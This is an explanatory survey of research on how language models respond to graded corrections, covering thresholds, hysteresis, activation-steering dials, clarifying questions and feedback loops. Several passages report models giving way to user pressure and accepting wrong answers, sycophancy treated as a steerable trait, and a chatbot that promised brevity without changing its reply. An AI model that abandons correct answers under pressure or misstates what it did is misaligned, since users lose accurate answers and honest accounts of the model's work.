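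Haiku carried out requests for specific percentages exactly, but numbers work less well for style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, gave Qwen3-8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7". The intensity rose by an average of only 0.32 points for each extra point requested, so a user would have to ask for about three points to get one. These intensities were scored by a judging model that agreed moderately well with people. Some models in Cheng and colleagues' tests erred in the opposite direction and overshot the requested formality.

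Newer commercial models can overreact too. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash to write passages at five levels of difficulty, with a single prompt and no feedback on the level. Only 21% to 32% of the passages fell in the target range. The second level's range was centered on grade 9 and the third's on grade 11, but the passages averaged about grade 6 or 7 for the second level and about grade 17 for the third. A two-grade difference in the target therefore became a difference of at least nine grades in the text.

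## When behaviour jumps from one interpretation to another

Small corrections are hardest to use when a model seems to ignore several requests and then overreacts to the next one. Such a jump can have at least four causes, which call for different responses from the user.

### Four kinds of jump

Suppose increasingly strong requests for an informal letter produce formality scores of 58, 57, 54, 42 and 39. The fall from 54 to 42 may be the steep part of a continuous curve. The user can check by sending requests that are stronger than the third but weaker than the fourth. If these produce scores such as 50 and 46, the curve is continuous and smaller corrections will reach the target.

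At a true threshold, the gap in behaviour stays the same size however close together the two requests are. Some thresholds are desirable, since a model asked whether a number is larger than 42 should change its answer abruptly at 42. Others are hard to foresee. Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5 that a task already took 89% of working time and asked for an increase, using different adverbs to describe its size. With "slightly", "moderately" and the other weak words, the model made a small increase in every run. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it made no change in any run, and typically replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to no change in 29 of 30 runs, while "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30. The differences between words are too coarse to show whether these results reflect a true threshold or a very steep curve.

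A request can also have two meanings. A user who writes "tone it down" may want a less formal letter and get a less forceful one. The user can test for this by spelling out the meaning without changing the strength of the request. If the jump disappears, ambiguity was the cause. Tabach suspects that a double meaning explains why "moderately" produced a smaller share than "slightly". The model may have taken "moderately" to mean "keep it moderate". Asking for an increase "by a moderate amount" would test this.

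The fourth possibility is hysteresis, where behaviour depends on the path taken. Suppose the user adds requests until the letter turns chatty, then withdraws them one at a time. With hysteresis, the letter stays chatty past the point where it first changed, instead of turning stiff again there. Detecting this requires a test that both adds and withdraws requests.

### How evidence adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of why a model may hardly respond at first and then change quickly. They treat the model as weighing latent concepts, which are ways of behaving that it learned in training and can recognise from the text in front of it. Let c be the concept "write a chatty letter", c′ the alternative, and x the user's messages so far. Bayes' rule gives the odds between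 them:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before any messages. The second is how much more likely the messages would be if the user wanted a chatty letter. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds now = log-odds at the start + evidence from message 1 + evidence from message 2 + …

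Log-odds of ℓ correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ), which follows an S-shaped curve as ℓ rises. Suppose the log-odds of a chatty letter start at −6 and each correction adds 1.

| Corrections | Log-odds | Probability of a chatty letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 7 | 1 | 73% |
| 9 | 3 | 95% |

The first two corrections together raise the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while the sixth and seventh, which are no stronger, raise it by 46.

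In the model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to data, evidence accumulates more slowly than this. Earlier work had found that each further example in a prompt surprises a language model less, following a power law. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where b is the starting point, N is the number of examples, and γ and α set how fast evidence builds up. The last term is the effect of activation steering at strength m, which shifts the starting point. If γ were 1 and α were 0.5, log-odds of −6 would take 36 examples to reach zero instead of 6. The rise from 27% to 73% would stretch from the 25th example to the 49th, so slower accumulation makes the change more gradual as well as later.

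In one test, Bigelow and colleagues used sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, and swapped the meanings of the labels so that the model had to work out the new meanings from examples. The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.96 with the probability that the model used the swapped labels.

The main tests used five personality types, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model saw up to 128 statements with the answers such a person would give, then answered yes or no to a new statement. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average correlation between predictions and results was 0.98, and it was 0.97 for predictions of how many examples it would take to reach 50%. The formula also worked well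 for two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The evidence is narrower than these correlations may suggest. Most of it comes from yes/no answers by models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the sentiment test had three labels and a 70-billion-parameter Llama also gave a correlation of 0.98. The larger model adopted a personality after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller ones. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so the results are weaker evidence about any single conversation. The examples also all pointed the same way, whereas someone editing a letter gives instructions and sometimes reverses them.

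The sum in the formula is the same in any order, but real models are sensitive to order. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence moved the stated beliefs of four models further when it came first in a list of ten. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations in different orders and got different final predictions, while a standard statistical method always gave the same one. The additive account is therefore a good approximation for a steady run of similar evidence, but less certain for a conversation that changes course.

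### Why the user still meets a jump

Whether the model in the table jumps depends partly on the measure. Its probability of writing a chatty letter rises suddenly, but its log-odds rise in a straight line, with each correction adding the same amount. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score with a built-in cut-off can create an apparent transition where the underlying behaviour changes smoothly. Claims of sudden change that rest on a single pass-or-fail score therefore deserve some suspicion.

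This doesn't help the user much, because they see only the letters. If the model always produces its most likely output, every letter is stiff while the log-odds are below zero and chatty once they are above it. Randomness makes the switch less abrupt but doesn't remove it. If each draft is an independent draw with the probabilities in the example, the first chatty letter appears after the fifth, sixth or seventh correction in about 74% of conversations.

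The early corrections work, but their effect is hard to see. The first one moves the model a sixth of the way to the switch, while the user sees almost the same letter as before. The user may naturally respond by asking more forcefully, which makes the next request more likely to carry the model far past the switch. Asking for several drafts at each step would give some warning. After three corrections, about 5% of drafts would already be chatty, so a batch of 20 would include at least one chatty draft about 62% of the time.

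Keeping the log-odds near zero doesn't help, because it gives the same mix of stiff and chatty letters as the earlier two-level example.

### Finding transitions in a model's outputs

Arnold and colleagues developed a way to search for transitions without choosing in advance which behaviour to score. They vary one quantity in even steps, such as a number in the prompt, and collect many outputs at each step. For every point between two steps, they pool the outputs from a few settings on either side. They then calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from:

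dissimilarity = average of (2 × probability given to the correct side − 1)

The result is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. A peak marks a possible transition.

With the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", two models trained to follow instructions or chat showed a clear peak around 42. Models without that training showed none, which suggests that they weren't comparing the numbers. When the prompt was only a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because they encode numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. A user would have had no way to expect a change there.

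A peak could come from a threshold or a steep curve, and finer steps can help tell them apart. On a smooth curve, the dissimilarity between neighbouring settings falls with the square of the distance between them, so halving the steps cuts the peak to about a quarter. The peak wouldn't shrink at a true threshold. This check suits numerical settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Pythia's smallest model had one peak at a temperature near 0.02 and another near 0.5. Arnold and colleagues think the second may be a gradual crossover, partly because they also found it in a basic program that picks words by their overall frequency.

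The method needs many outputs. The test with 42 used 10,280 for each number. The method can also use the model's probabilities, but chatbot users rarely see these. For someone correcting a letter, it is more useful as a definition of what to look for than as a practical test.

### Theories of tipping points

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) uses the workings of the model itself to derive a formula for when its output switches from good to bad partway through a reply. In their account, the model spreads its attention over a growing number of good words until the combined result matches a bad word better. The prompt and the training fix the moment of the switch before the reply begins. The formula is exact for a single simplified attention head, but a chatbot has many heads arranged in layers. Johnson and Huo checked the formula against a simulation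 of the same head, so the agreement confirms their algebra but doesn't show whether the formula works for real chatbots.

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extended the theory to many layers and tested it on seven real models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. Without any constants fitted to the models, the theory correctly predicted whether the output would switch immediately or after a delay in 19 of 21 cases. This is better evidence, although always guessing the more common outcome would also have got some cases right. The models are also old and small, and the theory predicts a switch during one reply, not how a correction will affect the next one.

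The evidence for "transition-inducing prompts" is much weaker. In *Waking Up an AI*, Sato (2025) wrote short prompts meant to trigger a rapid change in a chatbot's tone and had two other language models judge the replies. Emotional prompts got warmer replies than a neutral one, which shows that a prompt's tone affects the tone of the reply. For each prompt, one judge scored three replies five times each, and the other scored a single reply five times. The judges didn't find consistent points at which the tone changed. The experiment couldn't have distinguished a threshold from an ordinary difference anyway, because Sato compared separate prompts instead of changing one gradually.

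### Withdrawing a correction

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) is the most direct test of hysteresis so far. A simulated user pressed a model to accept a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, first mildly and then insistently, and then withdrew the pressure. Shnaidman measured hysteresis as the probability of the wrong answer after the withdrawal minus its probability in a conversation without pressure.

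For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the average probability of the wrong answer on one test rose from 0.17 to 0.90 under pressure. When the user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages, the probability fell only to 0.67. The 7-billion-parameter version recovered almost completely on the same test, with the probability falling from 0.93 to 0.11, but on a harder test it fell only to 0.34.

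Pairing each of the seven models with each of the two tests gave 14 combinations. The table shows how many returned to normal under a strict standard that also covered accuracy and confidence.

| What followed the pressure | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore it | 2 |
| The user admitted the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction told the model to disregard it | 2 |
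| The user asked the model to check its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaced the conversation | 12 |
| The messages containing the pressure were gone | 14 |

Removing more of the messages helped only gradually. In five of the worst pairs, the average excess probability of the wrong answer was 0.46 with the whole conversation. It fell to 0.41 without the most insistent message, to 0.28 without the two strongest, and to zero without any of the messages.

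Full recovery after deletion is unsurprising, because the pressure never changed the model's weights. It affected the model only through the text that the model rereads before each reply. A retraction adds to that text without removing the pressure. Asking the smallest model to ignore the pressure undid roughly 40% of the pressure's effect, measured in log-odds. A simple additive account can explain this if a retraction is weaker evidence than the claims it withdraws. Shnaidman's result therefore shows that withdrawal fails to restore behaviour, but not that the model has two stable states under the same balance of evidence.

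For that stronger kind of hysteresis, the model's replies would have to reinforce themselves. Let q be the probability of a chatty reply, u the combined push of the user's messages, and αq the pull from chatty replies already in the conversation. Behaviour settles where

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + αq))

A theorem in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) covers equations of this form. If α is 4 or less, each u has one settled value of q, and the curve is continuous however steep it gets. Above 4, a stiff and a chatty style are both stable over a range of u. With α = 8, the letter turns chatty when u rises past about −2.9, but turns stiff again only when u falls below about −5.1. To reverse the switch, the user has to push u about 2.1 units below the point where it happened.

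It is unclear whether real chatbots have such a strong pull, but their replies do tend to repeat earlier behaviour. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found that, on one set of questions, three open models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request and about 33% of the time after answering it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns. Some of this repetition may come from the questions, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar ones next to each other, and the effect weakened when they mixed topics. A reply's influence also fades over later turns. If each reply depends only on the one before it, that influence falls to 57% of its previous level with each turn and to about 6% of its original level after five.

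Withdrawn instructions can persist too. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model often kept following requirements the user had cancelled, especially when there were many other requirements, while stronger models didn't. *StateWise* (2026) found that training Llama to follow requirements better made it return to cancelled ones about twice as often. Making corrections stick may therefore make them harder to withdraw. One remedy is to keep a separate list of the requirements still in force and give the model a new specification compiled from it, much as restating the task worked for Shnaidman.

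Asking the model to think again is less reliable. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that telling a model to reconsider after supporting evidence was withdrawn changed its accuracy by −0.8 to +8.6 percentage points, depending on the task. *Layered Mutability* (2026) edited an AI agent's description of itself and then restored the original, but the agent's replies didn't return to normal. The memories it had built up in the meantime might explain this, but so might a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

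Hysteresis in the strict sense has hardly been measured. A proper test would strengthen an instruction in small steps, weaken it through the same steps, and compare the replies at each level. It would also have to separate the effects of the user's messages from those of the model's own earlier replies, which Shnaidman's experiment did not do.

### Asking which meaning the user intends

If a jump comes from ambiguity, a clarifying question can do more than a series of small corrections. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under one meaning than under the other adds 6.9 units of log-odds, about as much as seven of the corrections in the earlier example.

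It helps to ask for clarification early. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) gave two models the same information in different orders. Both succeeded less often when the ambiguous version of a task came before the clarification than when it came after. The effect may partly reflect the position of the information in the prompt, but it fits the finding that earlier text continues to influence a model after a user's correction.

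However, models rarely ask for clarification on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses have played. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question, even the models that asked most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. They asked even less when also given relevant passages from Wikipedia. The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

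Programming assistants also choose an interpretation without telling the user. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "clean up" data, which a model may take to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Guessing like this was the most common failure when the assistant had only one turn. Some assistants did ask, but with questions too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?"

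Training can target both problems. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for questions whose answers make the correct final response more likely. The reward is the logarithm of that change in likelihood, so a vague question gets a small reward. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the decision to ask depends on how useful the answer would be. Both papers used simulated users who knew exactly what they meant, but a real user may not have noticed that a request has two meanings, or may not have decided which one they want.

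A clarifying question can also be about the wrong ambiguity. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found this to be a typical failure of systems that ask first. It proposes giving several interpretations at once, each with its own answer. If a user says "tone it down" about a letter, a chatbot could offer one version that is less formal and another that is less forceful, and the user could pick one without explaining the difference.

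## Whether a numerical dial works better than words

There are only a few words between "slightly" and "drastically", and a model may treat several of them alike. Activation steering replaces the word with a number, which an engineer can change by as little as they like. If behaviour then changes smoothly, the wording caused much of the unevenness seen with verbal corrections. If behaviour still jumps, the cause is more likely to be in the model.

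### From examples to a direction

To build a steering direction, an engineer collects two contrasting sets of texts, such as 50 chatty letters and 50 stiff ones. The engineer runs them through the model, records the activations at one of its layers, and averages each set. The direction is the difference between the averages:

v = average activation for chatty letters − average activation for stiff letters

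Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the chatty average is (3, 1) and the stiff average is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). Adding v at strength λ = 0.5 turns the activation (2, 2) into (3, 1.5), and λ = 0.25 moves it half as far. Another way to find the direction is to train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights.

Steering strength has no natural unit. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* compared directions from a classifier with directions from averages on three small models. On two of them, the classifier directions needed about 20 times the strength to have a similar effect. On the third, the classifier directions worked at strengths more than 20 times lower than on the other two. A strength that works for one model and method is therefore almost no help in choosing a strength for another model or method.

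### Mild fear in words and in numbers

The most direct comparison of words with numbers comes from Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, choose between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. When no emotion was induced, the model nearly always took whichever option was worth more on average.

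In the verbal version, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel fear and used a word to specify how strong it was. Even "mild" fear could bring gambling close to zero at every payoff tested. In the numerical version, the researchers added a fear direction to the model's activations. Gambling fell gradually as they increased the strength, and the model still gambled more often when the gamble paid better.

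To measure the model's caution, Tak and colleagues assumed that it values a sum x at x^ρ, where a lower ρ means more caution. Stronger fear steering lowered ρ smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. If the model uses the probabilities as stated, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $48 for certain when ρ is 0.95 and $42 when it is 0.8. The gain the model needed before it would accept an even chance of losing $10 also rose, from about $10 to about $15. When a prompt for medium fear was used instead, the model rejected nearly every gamble of this kind.

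At high steering strengths, the model's choices depended less and less on the payoffs, so it was no longer doing the task properly. In one example, the larger Qwen3-8B was choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow under strong fear steering. Its output became confused about whether the task was to pick the better option or the worse one, and it repeated itself at length before answering.

The result is better evidence against indirect instructions than against words in general. The prompt asked the model to play a part, and in its written reasoning, the model worked out what a frightened person ought to choose. The prompt used "mild" to describe the fear and never asked the model to gamble slightly less. Across the full set of tasks, steering also had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting. For Olmo3-7B, prompts gave cleaner results than steering when the researchers estimated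 ρ.

### How wide the useful range is

A dial is most useful if there is a wide range of settings between too little and too much. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* mapped this range for 150 concepts, from "response contains emojis" to "responds in the persona of a caring peer". The researchers applied each concept to the same 50 prompts at up to 45 strengths, producing about 1.4 million texts. Another model classified the steering in each text as too weak if the concept was missing, too strong if the text no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. For emojis, success meant an ordinary answer with an emoji in it, while too much steering produced a long string of them.

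For some concepts, steering went from having no effect to causing damage within a narrow range of strengths. For others, the effect changed gradually and steering worked over a wide range. The strengths that worked also varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts.

Averaged over all strengths, steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method. This average includes many settings that nobody would keep, so it suggests that the useful range is narrow rather than nonexistent. Someone who can try several strengths should do better. A narrow range is easier to hit with a number than with words, because the engineer can always try a setting between one that did nothing and one that did damage.

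Simple formatting was harder to steer than style or persona. Success rates were 7% to 15% for features such as emojis and capital letters, compared with 13% to 30% for broader habits such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. People who use prompts would expect roughly the opposite, since "write in capitals" is a very clear instruction.

An engineer searching for a good strength can discard many bad settings without waiting for complete texts. A program that examined the model's activations over the first six tokens predicted which of the three groups a text would fall into. On concepts it hadn't seen, it scored about 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too low to guarantee a correct prediction.

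### Giving the dial a scale

Even on a smooth dial, a user can't tell from a strength of 1.5 how chatty the letter will be. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strength relates to effect, so that a user could request a level of a trait directly. They trained a small controller that takes a description of the trait and computes how to change the current activation, instead of adding a fixed direction. The language model stayed the same, and a single number still set the strength.

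They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, humour and apathy, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100. For each trait, they averaged the scores on ten questions at each of a series of strengths, then fitted the closest curve that never goes down as strength increases. For example, if strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give average scores of 30, 50, 46 and 70, the fitted curve replaces both 50 and 46 with their average, 48. A request for 60 then falls between 48 at strength 3 and 70 at strength 4, so the program sets the strength to 3 + (60 − 48) / (70 − 48), or about 3.55.

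The researchers then requested levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for every trait and measured the results on ten new questions. A level counted as reachable if it lay within the fitted curve, and as coherent if the answers also averaged at least 75 out of 100 for intelligibility.

| Model | Reachable, out of 28 | Reachable and coherent | Mean error on reachable levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 19 | 6.1 points |
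| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 20 | 6.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 13 | 4.7 points |

For sycophancy in Qwen, the four requests produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. This is far closer to proportional control than the verbal requests for formality achieved, although the tasks and scoring differed. Gemma had the smallest error but could reach only half of the levels. Many of the missing levels were outside the dial's range. Optimism, for instance, had only one reachable level on each model. The dial could only add to a trait, so it couldn't produce a level below the model's usual one.

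The averages also hide some poor results. When asked for levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for making things up, Llama produced 38, 46, 64 and 71. The requests spanned 60 points, but the behaviour spanned only 33. All of these figures are averages over 100 answers, so a user who requests 60 may get an answer well above or below that.

Further training of the controller changes the scale. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller for longer, the strength needed for a sycophancy level of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Someone still using the old scale would have applied 70% more strength than needed. The researchers didn't measure how much this would have changed the results, but the size of the shift is a good reason to measure the curve again after every update. The same presumably applies to updates of the language model, since the curve depends on both.

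### Letting feedback set the strength

Another option is to adjust the strength as the error changes, instead of measuring the whole curve in advance. Zhang's loop, described at the start, did this by measuring how strongly the model favoured the right answer. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used a feedback loop inside the model, which moves from layer to layer rather than from draft to draft. At each layer, the error is the average activation for examples with the desired quality minus the average for examples without it.

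They borrowed a standard industrial design, the PID controller, which combines three terms:

correction = P × current error + I × sum of past errors + D × latest change in the error

Nguyen and colleagues showed that ordinary steering amounts to using only the first, proportional term. With that term alone, a constant disturbance leaves a permanent error. Suppose each step removes half the error but something also adds 2. An error of 8 becomes 6, then 5, then 4.5, and settles at 4, where the correction and the disturbance cancel out. The second, integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing as long as any error remains and can remove the last 4. But it can push past the target, because the sum takes time to shrink. The third, derivative term slows the approach and reduces the overshoot. When they plotted the error across the layers of Qwen2.5-3B, it behaved this way under each kind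 of controller.

The stability claims assume that each layer's response is roughly proportional near the desired activations, and that everything else, including differences between examples, is a disturbance of limited size. The integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. The derivative term is guaranteed to reduce the first overshoot only if the error falls steadily beforehand.

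The published condition for the integral term limits the size of each layer's response but not its sign, so it doesn't prevent the error from growing. For example, if the layer response is −0.5, each layer halves the error and reverses its sign. With P = 1 and I = 0.25, this response meets the condition, but the error eventually grows by about 11% per layer. The proof misses this case because one equation has a sign error. The problem may be rare in practice, since Nguyen and colleagues observed responses in the right direction, but the same weakness caused half of Zhang's runs with averaged directions to fail.

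Even a correct proof would cover only the activations. The controller doesn't measure the text, so it could bring the internal error to zero while the letter stayed too formal. The evidence that the controller improves behaviour comes from separate tests. In one, Llama3-8B continued 1,000 prompts chosen to test for toxic language. A classifier rated 5.8% of the continuations toxic without steering, 1.2% with the best version of proportional steering, and 0.7% with all three terms. The last two figures varied between runs, and their ranges overlap. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell only from 65.3% to 64.5%.

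### Building the control into the model

Researchers extract steering directions after training, from a model that never learned to respond to them. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model, Mancelle-3B, to accept control signals during its original training. Through a channel separate from the text, the model received a partial list of features present or absent in the next stretch of text, and it learned to use the list to predict the words. An operator can later set the features to steer what the model writes.

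Earlier text can pull the model back towards old behaviour. The separate channel addresses this because the conversation can't alter the signals in it. Castillo and colleagues report that steering in Mancelle-3B was stronger than prompting or activation steering on comparable open models, and held up better against prompts designed to undo it.

This makes corrections more dependable but not finer. Each of the 844 available controls can be set only to present, absent or unspecified, so no single control can make a letter slightly less formal. An operator could perhaps approximate that by combining several related controls.

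### Smooth inputs and uneven outputs

Turning a dial smoothly doesn't guarantee that the output will change smoothly, because the model still has to choose words. If it always picks the likeliest word, a tiny increase in the dial setting can change the opening of a letter from "Dear" to "Hi", and the model then writes the rest of the letter to match.

If the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the probability of any particular text changes continuously with the dial's strength, and so does the average score of texts up to a given length. The dial's average effect therefore has no true threshold, although the curve can be very steep, as in the S-shaped responses that Bigelow and colleagues explained by accumulating evidence. The smooth results for fear and personality traits were averages over many answers, so they fit this account but don't show that individual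 answers change smoothly.

Images offer some evidence about individual outputs. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the strength of a "cyberpunk" direction in an image generator, a picture of a woman with an umbrella gradually took on neon colours while its content stayed recognisable. But an image can change slightly at every point, and a sentence can't. The concepts that went from no effect to damage within a narrow range show that text can respond abruptly to a number too, although sorting texts into only three groups may have made some of those changes look sharper than they were.

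Even a precisely set dial can change things the engineer didn't intend, because a direction contains everything that differed between the two sets of examples. In Tak and colleagues' tests, steering Qwen3-4B towards anger made it recommend more public assistance for people in hardship, whereas angry people in earlier psychological studies recommended less. The researchers suggest that their direction may have mixed anger at a person with moral outrage about a situation. If so, a finer dial wouldn't separate the two, because every setting pushes the model along the same mixed direction.

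## Whether rounds of feedback remove errors

Unlike the formality of a letter, the answer to a sum is either right or wrong. The useful measures of feedback meant to fix mistakes are therefore how many wrong answers each round corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Models don't fix every mistake even when the critic knows the answer. When the critic doesn't know it, feedback can make more right answers wrong than it corrects.

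### When the critic knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how much models improve when the feedback is nearly perfect. A model answered a question and a program checked the answer. If it was wrong, a critic explained the mistake without giving away the right answer. The critic had that answer and, where one existed, a full solution. The model then tried again with all its earlier attempts in view, for up to ten rounds. The test covered three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine sets of questions.

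Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below that level on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to a handful of problems.

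More informative feedback helped. The three grades of feedback were a bare statement that the answer was wrong, a critique by the same model after it had seen the solution, and a critique by GPT-4.1 mini. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with the best critiques, 26.7 points more than with the bare statement. But poor critiques explained only a minority of the errors that remained. Another model classified 63% to 100% of the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved, depending on the test, as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often stuck to one or two wrong options, although eliminating each rejected option would eventually have left only the right one.

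Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why models get stuck on wrong answers. Neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor the number of reasoning steps a problem needed predicted whether the model would improve. Models were no more likely to get stuck on familiar topics, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers in each round and discarding any that had already proved wrong worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

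Errors may persist after feedback partly because models copy earlier text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that operate software by writing commands. Once a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, every model became more likely to write the same command again. The models' preferred output repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content.

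Newer models still leave errors after feedback, though the reasons may be changing. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, in which a teacher that knew the solutions gave feedback on hard problems. GPT-5 generally gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every model left many problems unsolved after several rounds. In an everyday example from the paper, a user told a leading chatbot to be concise, and it promised to keep its responses short but left its long explanation unchanged.

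The best evidence on current models comes from robotics. In *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. The only feedback after a failed attempt was that it had failed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and 86.7% within three, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 47.5% and 82.5%. Retries worked better when the model kept the record of its earlier attempts, so the improvement didn't come only from having more tries. Telling these two models the hidden cause removed most of their remaining errors, while weaker models also had trouble carrying out the fix. This suggests that the strongest models mainly had trouble finding out what had gone wrong, at least on tasks where knowing the cause nearly gives away the solution.

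Training can also improve how models use feedback. Klissarov and colleagues rewarded models for reaching the right answer within a set number of turns, while a teacher gave hints after each wrong answer. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test with feedback, and the improvement carried over to coding and puzzles. But the teacher gave hints only after wrong answers, so the model got no practice keeping a right answer when the feedback was mistaken.

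### Editing the answer instead of describing the change

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, identify three ways a correction sent as a message can fail. The model may spoil something that was right, ignore the correction and repeat its mistake, or make the correction and then reason wrongly from it. They suggest that the user instead edit the wrong words in the model's answer, delete whatever depended on them, and let the model continue from there. The mistake then no longer appears in the text the model reads.

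In the main tests, GPT-5-mini played the user. It had access to the correct answer when it wrote critiques, and for the new method it also edited the text. The table shows the share of questions each model had solved by its tenth answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | Correction described | Edited answer sent as a message | Model continues from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
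| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, science | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Continuing from an edited answer worked best in all four cases. The fourth column helps explain why. It shows the results when the model received the edited answer as a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in its context. On the science questions, this gave most of the benefit, which means that much of the difficulty was in applying the correction in the right place. For Qwen on mathematics, the new message gave no benefit, and results improved only when the model continued from the edit without the earlier conversation.

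The comparison somewhat favours editing, because GPT-5-mini did part of the work for much smaller models. But only 41% of its edits to Gemma's mathematics answers were appropriate, and a human expert might do better.

Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles to track each grid entry from round to round. When the user described corrections, the models kept more than 90% of the correct entries in each round. But they became less likely to fix the entries the user had pointed out, and eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the wrong entries the user hadn't mentioned. The accumulated conversation helped models keep correct entries, but made two of the three worse at finding further mistakes on their own.

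Fifteen people who had written research papers in English also tried both editing summaries themselves and describing corrections to the model, using summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above describing on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. When they described a correction, the model rewrote the whole summary and they had to read it all again. They gave the highest ratings to a mixture of the two methods, typically describing large changes and editing details themselves. Editing is little help to someone who can tell that a passage is wrong but doesn't know how to fix it.

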